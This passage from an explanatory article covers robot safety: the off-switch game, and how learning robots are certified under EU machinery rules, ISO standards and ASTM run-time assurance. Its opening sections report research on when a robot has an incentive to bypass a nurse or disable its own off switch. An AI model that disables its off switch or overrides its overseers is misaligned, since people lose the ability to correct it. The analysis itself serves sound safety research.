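Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always makes the right choice. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful.

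The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and human error reduces it further. For the medicine example, the table shows the effect of the nurse choosing wrongly 10% of the time, and the error rate above which the robot would do better to act without her.

| Robot's estimate that the dose is needed | Act at once | Wait for a nurse who is always right | Wait for a nurse who is wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
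|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A more capable robot will usually know more about what people need, so it moves down the table and has less reason to wait for a nurse who sometimes makes mistakes. If its estimate is right, bypassing her may be better for patients on average. But a robot that is 99% sure and wrong far more than 1% of the time is dangerous, because it bypasses the person who could have corrected it.

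Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and reach similar conclusions. For example, they say a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. But it would then make worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as finding that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be of much use.

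The original game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could look up the prescription itself, it might disable the switch, check the record and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person can see everything relevant, and proves that a robot may then have an incentive to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the robot may have received an urgent prescription change that the nurse hasn't seen. She would sensibly stop what looks like the wrong dose, so if the robot can't show her the change, the patient is better off if the robot doesn't let the nurse decide.

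## How can a robot that keeps changing be certified?

A hospital that buys the corridor robot usually can't check the robot's safety proofs or repeat its trials, so it relies on certification, in which the manufacturer or an independent body declares that the robot meets certain requirements. Ordinary certification assumes a fixed product. In a type examination, for example, an independent body examines one specimen, and the manufacturer then builds every copy to the same design. The result applies to the hospital's robot only while it matches the specimen.

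A robot that keeps learning soon stops matching the design that was approved. If 100 hospitals each buy one, their robots may learn different things, so one approved design can turn into 100 different controllers.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* sets out why people should believe that a product is safe. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that joins them. A small one for the corridor robot might look like this:

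- Claim: on dry floors, at up to 1 m/s, the robot stays at least 0.5 m from anyone who is standing still.
- Evidence: brake tests at a weight of 40 kg, measurements of the scanner's error, and the proof of the safety filter.
- Argument: the proof holds if the robot can brake at 2 m/s² and the scanner's error stays below a stated limit, and the tests show that the robot meets both conditions.

A change to the robot can invalidate the safety argument even if all the evidence is still true. The brake test results, for example, are still accurate after the heavier gripper is fitted, but they no longer support the argument. The safety case shows which claims relied on those tests.

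### What the EU requires of machines that change themselves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. It contains specific requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must design them so that:

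- the system doesn't make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space;
- software that performs safety functions can record data about its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for one year;
- it is possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

The corridor robot's task might be delivering medicine, and its movement space might be the corridors of two wards. The robot could learn a faster route between the wards, but it couldn't teach itself to take the lift to the kitchen.

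For all control systems, the manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The corridor robot could therefore retrain its task controller behind the filter, but it couldn't reduce the half-metre limit to save time. The risk assessment must also cover hazards from the ways the machine is intended to change, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them when it puts the machine on the market.

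The regulation also goes a little beyond physical safety. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it will do and why.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. Under the regulation, a self-evolving system that uses machine learning can perform a safety function, but the manufacturer must then involve an independent *notified body* in the assessment. A safety function is a protective task whose failure could increase a risk. A learned task controller behind a conventional filter would not normally trigger this requirement. When it does apply, the manufacturer can choose between a type examination, an assessment of its whole quality system and an examination of each machine.

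The regulation's main list of 38 defined terms doesn't include "self-evolving", so manufacturers and authorities could disagree about whether the term covers a person detector that learned from images before sale and hasn't changed since.

### Machinery and the AI Act

CEMA, an association of farm-machinery makers, warned its members that the EU's AI Act would treat self-evolving systems as high-risk and impose additional requirements. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO, changed this.

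The Omnibus moves machinery into a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's own, including those on quality management and monitoring after sale, and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, concludes that machinery manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

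The change was disputed. HumanXAI (2026), an unofficial source, describes industrial AI as the most contentious issue in the negotiations and reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised company heads he would seek exemptions. Tech Jacks Solutions, also unofficial, reports that an earlier round of talks failed because of disagreement over machinery and toys. In the final text, legislators accepted the manufacturers' point that the two laws might overlap, but they also required protection consistent with the AI Act. Nobody can judge whether the new rules provide that protection until the Commission has written them.

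The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance don't count.

This gives manufacturers a reason not to claim that a model protects people. Suppose a household robot's language model can stop the robot from serving peanuts to an allergic guest. The model may count as a safety component if the manufacturer presents this feature as protection, but probably doesn't if the manufacturer presents it as a convenience, even though the guest may rely on it just as much.

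### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

Laws usually set general requirements, and technical standards give engineers a way to meet them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the 2025 edition as the standard's first major revision since 2011, the result of nearly eight years of work.

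The old edition generally required safety-related control functions to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The new edition lists individual safety functions and gives each a default level, as IBF Solutions explains. Engineers normally calculate a function's dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network can miss a person even when every part is working.

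To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a person detector fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one robot would need more than 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish in 125 days, but only if their detectors stayed the same throughout.

IDEC, which makes industrial controls, highlights new sections on subjects such as cybersecurity and remote control, but none on machine learning. A learned safety function would presumably have to reach the same performance level as any other.

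The new definitions also affect what counts as a change. IDEC reports that a robot system includes its gripper, and that a full robot application also includes the task program. Only the application as a whole can qualify as "collaborative", so a new gripper or program changes what people approved. However, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, does not cover healthcare robots, household products or service robots in places open to the public, so the corridor robot would need a different standard.

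Existing standards don't fully cover robots that have to balance. According to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing association, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* was listed as a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft, which experts were still reviewing. DIN, the German standards organisation, lists a project to adopt it in Europe. That project excludes some dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acid.

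Nobody can know whether the standard will allow learned safety functions until its text is final. The question matters more for walking robots than for wheeled ones, because a walking robot may fall if it simply stops. A neural network that keeps a humanoid upright arguably performs a safety function all the time.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Aviation has a standard for software that can't be certified in the usual way. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also called F3269, is mainly for drones. It contrasts *design-time assurance*, which means showing before flight that each component is reliable enough, with *run-time assurance*, which means monitoring an unassured component during flight and taking over when it misbehaves. The unassured component, called the complex function, can be a neural network.

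This is the Simplex design with an added component that checks the incoming data. That component, the monitor, the switch and the backup (here called the recovery function) must all be *assured*, meaning there is enough evidence to show an acceptable level of rigour. The practice doesn't explicitly forbid a learned monitor, but a manufacturer would need evidence that learned software usually lacks.

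The designer must also calculate where the protection works:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. If the corridor robot's brakes are assured only on dry floors and its scanner only in corridors without glass walls, the coverage is dry corridors without glass walls. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within its coverage.

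ASTM lists easier upgrades as a benefit of run-time assurance, because a manufacturer can improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But the practice advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function, and to keep the false alarm rate acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration and industry both contributed to the thinking behind the revision. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom work at the agency or at Boeing, discuss it in a paper.

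| Document | What it covers | Does it allow a learned safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | most machinery sold in the EU | yes, but a notified body must assess it if it is self-evolving |
| ISO 10218:2025 | industrial robots and their applications | no special route is apparent |
| ISO 25785-1 | industrial robots that balance actively | undecided, because the standard is a draft |
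| ASTM F3269-21 | aircraft with unassured functions, mainly drones | only with the same assurance as other safety components |

### Three ways to certify a change

Suppose the manufacturer of the corridor robot wants to make two changes. A software update replaces the task controller with a retrained one that commands speeds of up to 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The heavier gripper raises the robot's weight to 50 kg and reduces its braking deceleration to 1.6 m/s².

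One option is to certify only the filter and leave the task controller free to change, as F3269 does. If the certificate covers speeds of up to 1 m/s, the filter can hold the updated robot to that speed, and nobody has to examine the new network. The manufacturer still has to show that the update didn't change the filter's files and doesn't take processor time from the filter. To run the robot at 1.5 m/s, the manufacturer must show that the brakes and scanner work at that speed, where the robot has to start braking 1.06 m from a person instead of 0.75 m.

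Certifying the gripper takes more evidence than certifying the update, because the gripper changes a number in the filter's proof. It may also pinch fingers, which a filter for driving doesn't prevent.

A second option is to approve a range of changes in advance. This works well for the gripper. The brakes apply a fixed force of 80 newtons, so the robot decelerates more slowly as its weight increases. Tests at 40 and 50 kg, together with this reasoning, cover every weight in between. The filter could then assume braking of 1.6 m/s² for every gripper, although the robot would stop slightly early with the light one.

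Neural networks have no similar order, so safe results from two versions are little evidence that a third is safe. An assessor would instead have to approve the process that produces new versions. For the update, the assessor would approve the permitted speeds, the training procedure and the admission gate with its hidden tests. The assessor could submit deliberately faulty controllers to see whether the gate rejects them.

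The range must also cover combinations of changes. If the filter still used the old braking figure, the heavier robot would stop 0.44 m from a person when moving at 1 m/s, but only 0.36 m away at 1.5 m/s. Reviewers who approved the update and the gripper separately could miss this smaller gap.

The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers a reason to plan changes in advance. A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again, but a change that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned doesn't count. The definition covers only unplanned changes that increase a risk and require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. On a literal reading, a hospital that fits an unplanned heavy gripper might not be covered, because the remedy is to change a number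 in the existing filter. The rule also refers to a person or company modifying a machine, not to a robot modifying itself. For changes that a robot makes to itself, the regulation relies on the manufacturer's original risk assessment and the ban on hazardous changes to settings.

The third option is to assess every version again. It is the only one that directly examines how each new controller behaves, so it can catch harms that the filter doesn't cover, such as delivering medicine to the wrong patient. It is also the slowest, and it delays safety repairs along with other updates. A robot that learns every night produces 365 versions a year, but if each assessment takes two weeks, the manufacturer can release at most 26 of them.

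| Approach | Evidence for the software update | Evidence for the new gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Certify only the filter | the filter is unchanged and still runs on time; brake and scanner tests if the speed limit rises | new brake tests and a revised filter; separate checks for pinching |
| Approve a range in advance | the update passed the approved gate and stays within the approved limits | its weight, shape and grip force lie within the tested range |
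| Assess every version | new trials of the whole robot, including its deliveries | new trials of braking, gripping and stability with the current software |

A manufacturer could reasonably combine these approaches. The filter can guard against collisions through many software updates, an approved range can cover changes of gripper, and a full assessment can wait until the robot gets a new task or safety function.

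There appears to be no public record of a regulator approving a robot that keeps changing its own safety functions in service. The EU's procedure for such systems doesn't apply until January 2027, and ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. The best precedent is one of ASTM's examples, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. The US Air Force accepted it as a filter around a human pilot, but the filter doesn't learn.
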